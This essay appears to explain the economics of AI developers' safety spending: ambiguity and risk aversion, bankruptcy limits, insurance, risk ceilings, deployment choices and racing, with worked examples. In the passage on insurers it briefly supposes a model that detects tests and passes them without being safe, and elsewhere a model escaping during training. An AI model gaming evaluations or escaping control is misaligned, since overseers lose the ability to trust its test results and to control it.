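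A developer who is averse to ambiguity may spend less on safety as a result. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, found conditions under which ambiguity aversion lowers spending on prevention. In their model, an ambiguity-averse decision-maker acts like a pessimist, giving extra weight to the scenarios in which a loss is most likely. If prevention lowers the probability of a loss by the same number of percentage points in every scenario, this pessimism doesn't make prevention more productive. It only makes a loss seem likelier, so each dollar spent on prevention seems more costly to give up.

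The cost effect also explains why ambiguity aversion can reduce safety spending. Suppose the developer with logarithmic utility thinks fixed danger is equally likely to be 0 or 20 points. If it is neutral about ambiguity, it uses the average of 10 points and spends $6.7 billion. If its ambiguity aversion leads it to give the worse scenario three times as much weight as the better one, it acts as if fixed danger were 15 points and spends $5.9 billion.

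Snow reached the opposite conclusion in 2011 by assuming instead that prevention removes the same proportion of the risk in every scenario. Alary and colleagues point out that the two results are consistent. When prevention works proportionally, pessimism about the danger makes prevention look more productive, and the productivity effect outweighs the opposing effect for the same reason as before. If the developer faces no fixed danger but thinks its reducible danger is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, the same three-to-one weighting raises its spending from $9.2 billion to $10.3 billion.

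Ambiguity aversion magnifies a developer's response to whichever danger the developer is unsure about, so it gives no general reason to be more careful. A developer unsure how dangerous its own models are would tend to spend more, while one unsure how careful its rivals are would tend to spend less. Ambiguity aversion lowers spending further if safety work itself makes the probabilities harder to know, a result Alary and colleagues found for prevention.

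### Why a company might act as if it were risk-averse

According to a standard argument in finance, a company should be risk-neutral. An investor who owns small stakes in hundreds of companies loses little when one of them has an accident, so she wants each company to maximise its average value.

Diversification protects an investor less against an AI catastrophe than against a factory fire, because an AI catastrophe could damage the whole economy and hit all of the investor's holdings at once. But the manager of one company may still count only that company's losses.

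*The Determinants of Firms' Hedging Policies* (Smith and Stulz, 1985) gives three reasons for a company to act as if it were risk-averse. Taxes can rise more than proportionally with profit, so steadier profits reduce the average tax bill. Bankruptcy is expensive because legal fees and disruption use up value investors would otherwise keep. And managers often have much of their wealth tied up in the company and can't diversify that risk away.

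The last reason applies to founders of AI companies whose wealth is mostly shares in one developer. Whether it applies to others also depends on how the company pays them. Shares lose value when the company does, but a stock option, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, can't be worth less than zero. Managers with many options gain from large successes and lose little more in a disaster than in a mild disappointment, so they may behave like the risk-loving developer in the table. Limited liability has a similar effect on shareholders.

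Froot, Scharfstein and Stein gave a different explanation in *Risk Management: Coordinating Corporate Investment and Financing Policies* (1993). Outside money costs a company more than its own cash, because investors can't easily tell good projects from bad ones. A company that loses its cash may have to abandon profitable projects, so a dollar is worth more to it when cash is scarce. The company then behaves as if its utility function were curved, even if its owners don't mind risk. This may be the best reason to take the logarithmic example seriously for AI developers, which need a lot of money for computing power and would find it harder to raise that money after an accident.

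Their theory also suggests that the example would fail if the company had nothing worthwhile to spend spare cash on after a loss. After a moderate accident, a developer would need money for repairs, lawsuits and its next model. After a catastrophe that led governments to ban advanced AI, leftover cash might be worth little to the company. In that case m₁ could be smaller than m₀, and a rise in fixed danger would then increase safety spending even if the owners disliked risk, because the developer would be less likely to regret spending the money.

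There is little evidence on which of these descriptions fits real companies. Peter calls the lack of empirical work the biggest shortcoming of research on self-protection. One test would be how a developer responds when a rival becomes more dangerous. If nothing else changed, a developer that cut its safety budget would be acting as if it were risk-averse, and one that kept its budget the same would be acting as if it were risk-neutral. In practice, a developer would also learn about its own systems from a rival's accident, and regulators might demand more testing, so its budget could rise even if it were strongly averse to risk.

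## Losses the developer does not pay, and limits on what it can spend

The developers in the examples so far could pay for the whole loss, but a catastrophe could easily cost more than any company owns. If we value each life at $10 million, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's expected value. An engineered pandemic could kill many times that number. The developer would go bankrupt, and the victims would bear the losses it couldn't pay.

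### When bankruptcy limits the loss

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how limited assets affect precaution under strict liability, where a company must pay for an accident whether or not it was careless. The company can't pay more than it has, so one with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. A company that can't cover the full harm (a "judgment-proof" company) therefore takes too little care, and it takes none if its assets are small enough.

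Suppose that a developer has assets of A = $40 billion, that p = 0.2e^(−s/5) as before, and that a catastrophe would do $80 billion of harm. In Shavell's model, the developer acts as if the harm were only $40 billion and spends $2.35 billion on safety. A risk-neutral developer that could pay for all of the harm would spend $5.8 billion.

Shavell assumed for simplicity that precaution takes effort, not money. He acknowledged in a note that spending on precaution would leave less money for the victims, but thought the effect unimportant. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that this effect can overturn the result. A bankrupt company loses whatever it has left, so if it hadn't spent money on safety, it would have lost that money anyway.

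Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, set the two models side by side. In their simplified version of Beard's, the company minimises

s + p(s) × (A − s)

and keeps spending until

−(∂p/∂s) × (A − s) = 1 − p

The right side is 1 for a risk-neutral developer that can pay in full. Here it is 1 − p, because with probability p the dollar spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims, who in effect pay for part of the safety spending.

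The developer in the example now spends about $2.6 billion, which leaves a 12 percent risk of catastrophe. It spends the same amount whether the catastrophe would do $80 billion of harm or $800 billion, because it loses everything either way. A developer that could pay for all the harm would spend $5.8 billion in the first case and $17.3 billion in the second.

Beard found that a company at risk of bankruptcy can even spend more on safety than is best for society. In the example with $80 billion of harm, this happens only if the developer has between about $81 billion and $86 billion, and the excess never exceeds $0.3 billion. The discount on safety equals the probability of catastrophe, so it is only one cent per dollar at a 1 percent risk, which makes underspending the more serious problem for rare catastrophes.

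If reducible danger doubles from 20 to 40 percent, the judgment-proof developer raises its spending from $2.6 billion to $5.7 billion. It also spends more when fixed danger rises. If a careless rival adds 20 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, the developer's spending rises to about $3.6 billion. The risk-averse developer with logarithmic utility cuts its spending from $9.2 billion to $5.3 billion in response to the same increase.

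The difference is that a catastrophe leaves the judgment-proof developer with nothing, however much it spent on safety, so it would lose any money it had saved by spending less. The more likely it is to go bankrupt, the less it expects to give up by spending a dollar on safety.

This increase depends on adding the two probabilities. If the rival's accident is independent of the developer's own, the developer's expected final assets are (1 − f)(1 − p)(A − s), where f is the fixed danger and p is now the risk from its own systems. A rise in f reduces expected final assets by the same proportion at every safety budget, so the best budget stays at $2.6 billion.

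Shavell found that a negligence rule reduces the problem, because a company that takes due care owes nothing. Suppose that due care means spending the $5.8 billion that a fully liable developer would choose. The developer with $40 billion would comply, because its best alternative costs $7.0 billion ($2.6 billion for safety plus an expected loss of $4.4 billion). But if the potential harm grows to $800 billion, due care costs $17.3 billion, so the developer would ignore the standard and spend $2.6 billion on safety. That is less than half of what it would spend if the potential harm were $80 billion.

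A judgment-proof developer has even less reason to limit the damage than to prevent the accident. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) gives the example of a company with assets of 100 and a 10 percent chance of an accident that does 120 in harm. Its expected payment is 10, because it can't pay more than its assets. That payment stays the same if the company skimps on limiting the damage and the harm rises to 240, but it doubles to 20 if the company skimps on prevention and the chance of an accident doubles. A company that will go bankrupt in any accident therefore spends nothing on measures that only limit the damage. An AI developer in that position might keep its alignment research and drop its plan for shutting down a misbehaving system.

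The table shows which way safety spending moves for a developer that is strictly liable and already spends something on safety. It is based on the assumption that safety work removes a share of the reducible danger and that fixed danger adds to the total.

| Developer | More reducible danger | More fixed danger | More harm in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, can pay in full | Spends more | Spends the same | Spends more |
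| Risk-averse, can pay in full | Spends more | Spends less | Could spend more or less |
| Judgment-proof | Spends more | Spends more | Spends the same |

Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof. Miceli and Segerson note that a firm may structure itself to shield its assets from liability, for example by putting a dangerous project in a subsidiary that owns very little. Economists have looked for this behaviour in other hazardous industries.

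### Budgets that are already spent

A developer can spend the amounts in the table only if it has the money. Suppose the risk-neutral developer facing an $80 billion loss can spend at most $4 billion on safety. It reaches that limit when baseline danger is about 14 percent. At 40 percent, another dollar of safety work would reduce its expected loss by $2.88, but it still can't spend more than $4 billion. The residual risk therefore rises from 6 percent to 18 percent.

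A limit on the whole company's resources is less rigid. A developer with a fixed number of chips can move some from training new models to safety research, but it gives up what the training would have earned. If the last dollar of training earns $1.50, the developer spends on safety only until the last dollar spent there saves $1.50. When the baseline danger is 20 percent, this requirement lowers its safety spending from $5.8 billion to $3.8 billion.

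When the danger doubles, the developer with limited chips raises its safety spending by $3.5 billion, the same increase as without the limit. But if the return on training also doubles, to $3, its safety spending stays at $3.8 billion. This is a realistic worry for AI because the same advance can make a model more dangerous and more profitable.

A company near failure may not respond to danger at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists financial distress and the motive to survive among the things that distort how much care a company takes. Suppose a developer must repay its lenders $10 billion next year. If it tests its new model thoroughly, it will have $9 billion by then, and the lenders will take all of it. If it skips the tests and releases the model early, it has a 30 percent chance of having $18 billion and a 70 percent chance of an accident that leaves it with nothing.

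The early release is worth $5.4 billion on average, less than the $9 billion from testing. But the owners prefer to release early, because that gives them a 30 percent chance of keeping $8 billion, while testing gives them nothing. Even if the chance of an accident rose to 90 percent, they would still prefer the early release. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Without the debt, the owners would keep the whole $9 billion from testing, so they would choose to test.

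### Risk ceilings

A risk ceiling forbids a developer from deploying a system while its residual risk is above a stated level. Suppose the ceiling is 2 percent and safety work again halves the risk for about every $3.5 billion spent. To deploy, the developer must spend at least 5 ln(θ/0.02) billion dollars, where θ is the baseline danger. That is $8.0 billion if baseline danger is 10 percent, $11.5 billion if it is 20 percent and $15.0 billion if it is 40 percent.

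If the developer can afford only $12 billion, it can meet the ceiling until baseline danger reaches about 22 percent, and its safety spending rises with danger up to that point. Beyond that, it can't deploy the system, and its spending collapses because it has no reason to keep paying for safety work unless it expects cheaper methods or more money.

A risk-neutral developer without a ceiling can show a similar pattern when safety problems become too hard. The result for the public is very different, because this developer stops its safety work and releases the system anyway, while under a ceiling the system stays off the market.

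The amount a developer must spend to meet a risk ceiling does not depend on its private loss, so an enforced ceiling can work even on a judgment-proof developer. Fixed danger, which the developer's spending cannot reduce, changes that amount only if the ceiling covers total risk. If total risk is capped at 2 percent and a rival contributes one percentage point, the developer must cut its own contribution to 1 percent. At 20 percent baseline danger, that raises the necessary spending from $11.5 billion to $15.0 billion. If the rival contributes two points, no amount of spending is enough. Gan has attached numbers to a ceiling of this kind, and some AI companies have adopted their own versions.

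### Compulsory insurance and liability caps

A law could also make the developer pay for the harm in advance by requiring it to insure against the full amount. Judgment-proof companies, which lack the assets to pay full damages, have little reason to buy such insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay.

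The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on what insurers can observe. Suppose the developer with $40 billion must insure against $80 billion of harm. If the insurer can check its safety work and charges a premium equal to the expected harm, the developer spends $5.8 billion on safety and $5.0 billion on the premium. Every reduction in risk lowers the premium, so the developer acts like one that could pay for the full harm.

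If the insurer can't check the developer's safety work, the premium doesn't depend on it, and the developer spends nothing on safety. The risk of catastrophe is then 20 percent, compared with 12 percent if the developer had no insurance and stood to lose its own assets.

Insurance requirements can also keep out useful companies that have few assets, as Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*. A minimum-asset rule is especially crude. In an example from his earlier paper, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some people who could easily pay the expected losses.

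Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for compulsory insurance in frontier AI, using nuclear power as the model. Under his proposal, developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap the amount. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap well above its assets, with compulsory insurance up to that cap, would make it pay for more of the harm than it does now.

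Trout also expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, since they take risks that others avoid. An insurance premium would turn an uncertain future loss into a definite present cost. Insurers would have to pool their money to cover such large losses, so they would share an interest in inspections and safety research. The nuclear industry offers some support for this. One nuclear insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. When two senior executives at a utility ignored warnings, the institute passed the warnings on to the utility's board and the government regulator, which led to the executives' dismissal.

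Trout argues that a cap far above about $200 billion would probably make developers do less business without making them more careful. Whether this is true depends on how quickly the returns to safety work diminish. Suppose that a catastrophe would do $800 billion of harm and insurers can check safety work. With a $200 billion cap, the developer in the example would spend $10.4 billion on safety, four times as much as it would without insurance, and leave a 2.5 percent risk of catastrophe. Without a cap it would be considerably more careful, spending $17.3 billion and leaving a risk of about 0.6 percent.

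Critics of regulation by insurance point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information, according to Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout responds by proposing that a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it insures, cover only catastrophes. A developer could not satisfy the law with its own insurance company. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the question but did not fund the research.

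Insurers may find AI safety work harder to judge than nuclear safety. An inspector can check a reactor's valves and its operators' training, but a model that can detect tests can pass them without being safe. If insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, Shavell's result implies that compulsory insurance could make matters worse. Insurance also can't cover every catastrophe. Trout leaves uninsurable risks to government schemes, and insurance couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction.

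### Customers who pay for safety

Business customers can give a developer a reason to invest in safety even if the developer pays for none of the accidents. In Tsoy's supply-chain model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies bear the cost when the language model gives bad legal advice. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for sales.

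A safer model saves the agencies money, so they are willing to pay more for it. But the provider gets only part of that saving through bargaining, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because lower accident costs help each agency take sales from its competitors.

In the model, the effect of higher accident costs also depends on whether training can reduce them. Doubling the costs that training can reduce raises the agencies' target for total safety training, by about 41 percent when β = 1. If the costs that would remain even after perfect training rise, investment tends to fall, because the agencies sell less and so have fewer accidents to prevent. This is another way that fixed danger can reduce safety spending, even when nobody is averse to risk.

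Shifting existing liability from the agencies to the provider raises the provider's fees by the amount the agencies save on accidents, so everyone's safety investment and profit stay the same. Adding new liability can raise or lower investment. In Tsoy's formula, investment depends on the avoidable accident cost multiplied by the margin between the highest price consumers would pay and the cost that training can't reduce. If new liability raises the avoidable cost by 10 percent but shrinks the margin by 20 percent, the product falls by 12 percent and investment falls too.

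A government could instead set a minimum level of safety, but economists disagree about whether a weak minimum is harmless. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Suppose that without regulation the developer raises safety to 6 on some scale and the specialist raises it to 10. If the law requires specialists to reach 8, the developer may stop at 3, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist then stops at 8, and the final product is less safe than it would have been without the law.

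Laufer and colleagues proved that this can happen in a broad class of games with quadratic costs. It does not happen if the minimum applies only to the general-purpose developer. Suitable minimums for both companies can make both better off, because each can invest without worrying that the other will do less. Tsoy found no backfiring in his model. He attributes the difference to the cost formula Laufer and colleagues used and to their leaving out competition and bargaining between the companies. In both models, a minimum that is too strict can make companies abandon the technology.

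Tsoy's results cover ordinary errors, which become steadily rarer with more training data and, he assumes, cost little compared with the profits from the model. A catastrophe meets neither condition. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer customers bad advice, because the agency would otherwise bear the cost. It has much less reason to pay to reduce the risk that someone else uses the same model to start a pandemic, because nearly all the victims would be strangers.

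## Developers that can deploy less, later or weaker systems

A developer that finds its system more dangerous than expected can sell it to fewer customers, release it later or settle for a weaker one. Each option lowers the danger without any safety work but also shrinks the business that safety work protects. The developer can therefore spend less on safety in total even while spending more for each copy in use.

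### Spending per unit and spending in total

Choi's model of a business that adopts AI shows how this happens. The business chooses how widely to deploy AI, q, and how much to spend on defending it, d. Let C be the capability of the AI, λ the severity of a breach, and μ the business's readiness to use AI, such as orderly workflows. Its expected profit is

(C + μ)q − q²/2 − [q/(q + d)] × λqC − d

The first two terms are the benefits of AI minus coordination costs, which grow faster as deployment spreads. The fraction q/(q + d) is the probability of a breach. The loss if a breach happens is λqC, which grows with capability because more capable AI gets broader access.

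For any level of deployment, the business adds defence until q + d = q√(λC). Defence per unit of deployment is therefore

d/q = √(λC) − 1

if λC is above 1, and zero otherwise. Putting this back into the profit formula gives the best level of deployment when the business buys some defence:

q = C + μ + 1 − 2√(λC)

As breaches become more severe, the business defends each unit more heavily but deploys fewer units. Total defence is the defence per unit times the number of units, so it rises at first and then falls. It peaks when √(λC) = (C + μ + 3)/4.

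The table uses Choi's illustrative values of C = 2 and μ = 2. A severity index of 1 represents the global average cost of a data breach, which IBM put at $4.88 million for 2024. The last two rows apply the same formulas to more severe breaches.

| Breach severity (λ) | Deployment | Defence per unit | Total defence | Expected breach loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (retail) | 2.62 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 3.12 |
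| 1.25 (financial services) | 1.84 | 0.58 | 1.07 | 2.91 |
| 2.00 (healthcare) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.50 | 0.53 | 1.24 | 0.65 | 1.18 |
| 3.00 | 0.10 | 1.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Total defence peaks at about 1.13, when severity is about 1.5. Beyond that point it falls, even though the business takes more care with each unit, so an outsider who saw only the security budget would wrongly conclude that the business was becoming careless.

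The fall in total spending depends on the business being free to deploy less. Choi measures deployment as an index, not a percentage, and sets no upper limit on it, so only coordination costs stop it from growing. If a chip shortage limited deployment to 1 unit, the business would stay at that limit until severity reached 2. Its total defence would rise until then and fall afterwards.

Making a business pay for more of the harm can also lower its safety budget. Suppose a breach at the financial firm costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm. If the firm had to pay for all of the harm, its severity index would double to 2.5. It would more than double its defence per unit, but it would deploy so much less that its total defence would fall by about 40 percent. If a regulator could limit deployment but not influence defence, the best deployment would be lower still, at 0.26 instead of 0.53.

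The business may also prefer a weaker system. Choi compares a legacy system with a capability of 0.5 to a frontier system with a capability of 2. Given the financial firm's losses, the legacy system is worth 1.76 and the frontier system 1.69, so the firm keeps the legacy system. It then spends nothing on defending its AI, because λC is below 1, whereas it would have spent 1.07 with the frontier system.

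This preference for weaker AI disappears if the business can restrict what a capable system can access. It could also disappear under competition, which the model leaves out. Choi's industry figures illustrate the formulas and are not estimates of how much AI those industries use.

### From a business that uses AI to one that builds it

A developer faces a similar choice when its safety costs grow with use, as the costs of screening requests and investigating suspicious accounts do. Halving its customer base can roughly halve those costs. But the developer pays for alignment training only once, however many users the model has.

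Suppose that safety work is a one-off cost and that halving the release halves the probability of catastrophe. The earlier risk-neutral developer, with $80 billion to lose, would earn $12 billion from a full release before safety costs and expected losses. At 20 percent baseline danger, those costs and losses total $10.8 billion, so the developer spends $5.8 billion on safety and releases the system. At 40 percent, they would total $14.3 billion, so the developer does not release it.

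A half-sized release at 40 percent danger would earn only $6 billion, while the costs and losses would still be $10.8 billion, so partial release doesn't help. As danger grows, this developer raises its safety spending to about $7 billion. When baseline danger passes about 25 percent, it withdraws the system and its safety spending drops straight to zero, unlike total spending in Choi's model, which declines gradually.

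Deploying less also doesn't reduce dangers that arise before release. A model could cause a catastrophe before it has any customers if it escapes during training or if thieves steal it from the developer's servers. To reduce those dangers, the developer would have to build a weaker model or none.

### When safer systems invite more danger

If the healthcare business improved its containment enough to lower severity from 2 to 1.25, its expected breach loss would rise from 2.00 to 2.91 (last column of Choi's table), because it would deploy nearly twice as much AI. Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

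A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to build, C. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe, or survival, is e^(−C/S). The developer's satisfaction is C + k if there is no catastrophe and zero if there is one. The number k measures how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its expected satisfaction is

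e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

One more unit of capability raises the developer's satisfaction by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The best choice makes the two equal:

C = S − k

If k is larger than S, the developer builds nothing. Otherwise the probability of survival is e^(−1 + k/S), so the effect of more safety work depends on k.

| Safety work (S) | Survival if k = 0 | Survival if k = 1 | Survival if k = −1 |
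|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 37% | 47% | 29% |
| 10 | 37% | 41% | 33% |

If k is zero, the developer considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe. When safety work doubles, the developer doubles capability too, and the chance of survival stays at 37 percent. If k is positive, the developer prefers life without AI to the catastrophe, which seems the more natural assumption. It then more than doubles capability, so the added safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer would rather have the catastrophe than no AI.

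Aviation helps explain the positive case. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Safety work made flying attractive, which made crashes possible on a much larger scale.

If baseline danger doubles, so that every unit of capability is twice as dangerous, the developer is in the same position as if its safety work had been halved. With k = 1 and S = 4, the developer cuts capability from 3 to 1, and the chance of survival rises from 47 to 61 percent without any extra spending on safety.

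The model can also be used to work out how much the developer would pay for its own safety work. Suppose the chance of survival is e^(−θC/S), where θ is danger per unit of capability. If k is zero, the developer's best expected satisfaction is about 0.37 × S/θ. Doubling the danger therefore halves the value of each extra unit of safety work, so a developer that buys safety work at a rising cost per unit would buy less. The value of extra safety work also falls in the other two cases, provided the developer was building something before the danger rose.

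With a fixed release, by contrast, a developer usually spends more on safety when there is more danger that safety work can reduce, because the spending protects a system it has already chosen. A developer still choosing its system spends on safety partly so that it can build a more capable one, and when the danger is greater, each unit of safety work allows a smaller gain in capability.

### Why the effect may be smaller in practice

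These results assume that more capability is always worth having. Suppose instead that the developer gains nothing from going beyond C = 3, because it has run out of chips, customers or ideas. With k = 1, survival still falls to 47 percent as safety work rises to S = 4. At that point the developer has reached its capability limit, so further safety work raises survival, to 69 percent at S = 8 and 83 percent at S = 16.

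Aviation reached this stage long ago. Flying recklessly would save airline passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money, so airlines had little to gain from flying safer aircraft less carefully, and the chance of a crash per flight fell greatly. A racing driver gains much more from a little extra speed, and so has more reason to drive faster when the car becomes safer.

The limit also changes how a developer responds to rising danger. If a developer at S = 16 learns that its system is twice as dangerous, it keeps capability at 3, and the chance of survival falls from 83 to 69 percent. It would build a weaker system only if it became much more worried.

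Whether risk compensation matters for AI therefore depends on how much developers are already holding back. If they build the strongest systems they can regardless of danger, safety work has its full effect and bad news about the risk doesn't change what they do. If fear of a catastrophe restrains them, better safety methods may lead them to hold back less. OpenAI's pause over Astra suggests that developers hold back because of danger at least sometimes, but it doesn't show by how much.

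The effect also depends on the kind of safety work. In the formula, extra safety work makes highly capable systems cheaper to build at a given level of risk, so the developer has more reason to build them. A safeguard that works only on the moderately capable system a developer was about to release does much less to encourage building a stronger one.

A developer acts on the danger it perceives, which may differ from the real danger. If k is zero and the developer believes there is twice as much safety work as there really is, it chooses twice the capability it would choose with accurate information, and survival falls from 37 percent to 14 percent. More safety work still leaves survival unchanged, so a constant proportional error makes the developer less safe without changing the direction of its response.

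Errors do more damage when they lead a developer to misjudge a change. Suppose a new safety method raises S from 4 to 5 but the developer thinks it has risen to 8. With k at zero, the developer doubles capability and survival drops from 37 to 20 percent. If danger instead doubles and the developer doesn't notice, capability stays the same and survival drops from 37 to 14 percent. Tests that reveal the danger would restore survival to 37 percent because the developer would build a weaker system, even though the tests themselves make no system safer.

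### Waiting for better safety methods

Delay can replace safety spending if safety methods improve in the meantime. Suppose a year of outside research would halve the baseline danger, for free, for the earlier developer with an $80 billion private loss. Waiting would save the developer the roughly $3.5 billion of safety work needed to halve the risk, and the residual risk would be the same. The developer should wait if a year's delay would cost less than that, including lost sales and the chance that a rival releases first.

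Waiting saves this developer $3.5 billion whether baseline danger is 20 percent or 40 percent, so greater danger gives it no extra reason to wait. A developer that has reached the limit of its safety budget does have more reason to wait as danger rises. If that limit is $4 billion, waiting saves it $3.8 billion at 20 percent danger and $7.2 billion at 40 percent. A tight safety budget can therefore lead a developer to respond to greater danger by waiting instead of spending more.

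### Releasing a little to find out more

A developer that is unsure how dangerous its system is can also release it to a few people and watch what happens. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model this choice over two periods in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The developer decides how many people may use the system in the first period, and a larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. The developer then releases it to everyone or withdraws it. The developer can't buy safety work in this model, so testing and withdrawal are its only precautions.

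If the price a user pays covers the harm the developer expects to bear, the developer releases the system to everyone at once. Otherwise, it runs a test. The best test size depends on the ratio Λ, which compares the expected future gain from learning the answer with the expected loss on each user in the test.

In a simplified version, both periods matter equally and the chance of learning the answer is the square root of the share of users tested, so testing on a quarter of users gives a one-in-two chance. The best share to test is then (Λ/2)², or all users if that exceeds 1.

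Suppose each user pays $10 and the system has an 80 percent chance of being harmful. If a harmful system costs the developer $12 per user, the expected harm is $9.60, so the developer releases the system to everyone. If the cost is $15, the expected harm is $12 and the developer expects to lose $2 on each test user. But the system also has a 20 percent chance of being harmless and earning $10 per user later, an expected gain of $2. Λ is therefore 1, and the developer tests on 25 percent of users. If the cost rises to $20, it tests on only about 3 percent.

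As the danger grows, the developer therefore moves from full release to a large test and then to a small one. The test never shrinks to zero because testing has no fixed cost in the model. Guerreiro and colleagues note that if it did, the developer would neither test nor release some systems.

They say that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about its risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only restricted access to Claude Mythos. That decision fits the paper's model, but a company might also restrict an AI system just to keep it away from criminals, even if it expected to learn nothing.

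The developer counts only the harm it bears. If it bears half of the $20 in the example, its expected harm is $8 per user, so it releases the system to everyone without a test. An optimistic developer that bears all the harm but puts the chance of it at 40 percent does the same. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator set the size of the test and approve any wider release. In their model, this works even when limited liability prevents the developer from paying for all the harm, whereas charging the developer for the damage afterwards does not.

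Testing is useful only if the developer can reverse a release. If it can't, what it learns comes too late to use, and the best policy in the model is to allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm to society. The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. This assumption fits fraud or misinformation better than a catastrophe that a single user could start, because in that case a test on 3 percent of users could carry much more than 3 percent of the danger.

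## Competing developers that share the catastrophe

In the examples so far, a careless rival only added a fixed amount of danger. Real rivals choose how fast to work and how careful to be, and they respond to each other. Economists speak of a shared hazard when a catastrophe would harm every developer, whoever causes it. Each developer then has to worry both that a rival will win the market and that a rival will cause the disaster.

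Models of this situation differ on whether greater danger slows the race, largely because they make different assumptions about what a developer expects its rivals to do if it holds back.

### Safety that costs speed

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). Each team has a capability, which determines how fast it could build a powerful AI without precautions, and chooses a level of safety, which slows it down. The fastest team wins, and only its safety affects the chance of disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, in its own version of the race, that a team with little enmity would much rather see a rival win safely than see a disaster.

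The case of two teams that know each other's capability is simple enough to work out. Let safety, s, run from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk), and let each unit of safety cost one unit of speed. A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, where η is enmity, and a disaster is worth nothing. Suppose the leading team is ahead by Δ. The other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − η). It therefore stays behind as long as

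s ≤ Δ/η

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.5 without giving its rival a reason to overtake, so even the safest stable outcome has a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 75 percent.

Baseline danger can't vary in this model, because a team without precautions always causes a disaster. If we let it vary and call it θ, the chance of disaster is θ(1 − s) and the limit on safety becomes Δ/η − (1 − θ)/θ. In the example with the larger lead, raising baseline danger from 80 to 100 percent raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 50 percent. The leader can take more care because cutting corners has become less attractive to the team behind. Below about 77 percent, however, the leader's safety stays at 0.2, the level at which its rival can't overtake it even with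 no safety, so raising baseline danger raises the chance of disaster.

### When carelessness spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model with an adjustable level of danger. Developers work through a series of steps towards a large prize. Unsafe developers work m times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, so a behaviour can spread even if everyone would be better off without it.

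When the prize is large and close, two conditions describe what happens. Universal safety is better for the developers than universal carelessness if p is above 1 − 1/m, because the setbacks then cost more than the extra speed brings in. But safe conduct spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3m). The 3 arises because an unsafe developer can win the whole prize from a safe one and half of it from another unsafe one, while a safe developer can win only half the prize from another safe one and almost nothing from an unsafe one. In the band between them,

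1 − 1/m < p < 1 − 1/(3m)

safety is collectively better, but carelessness spreads.

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, this band runs from 33 to 78 percent. Suppose that p is 60 percent and that safe developers need 100 steps to reach a prize of 10,000. Ignoring the small gains and costs along the way, two safe developers earn an average of 50 per step each, while two unsafe ones expect 30 each. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one expects 60, so a developer does better by being unsafe when the other is safe. If p were 90 percent, the unsafe developer in that race would expect only 15.

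Developers in this race therefore mostly behave unsafely whether the risk of catastrophe is 10 or 70 percent, but by 70 percent their carelessness hurts them as a group. Above 78 percent, they mostly behave safely. With more than two developers, this upper limit is higher, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins.

Han and colleagues report that the limits stay the same if the racers share the setback. This is probably because a safe developer that loses the race has little left to lose in a setback. The result is less reassuring if the catastrophe would also destroy what the losers had before the race.

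### Dividing resources between speed and safety

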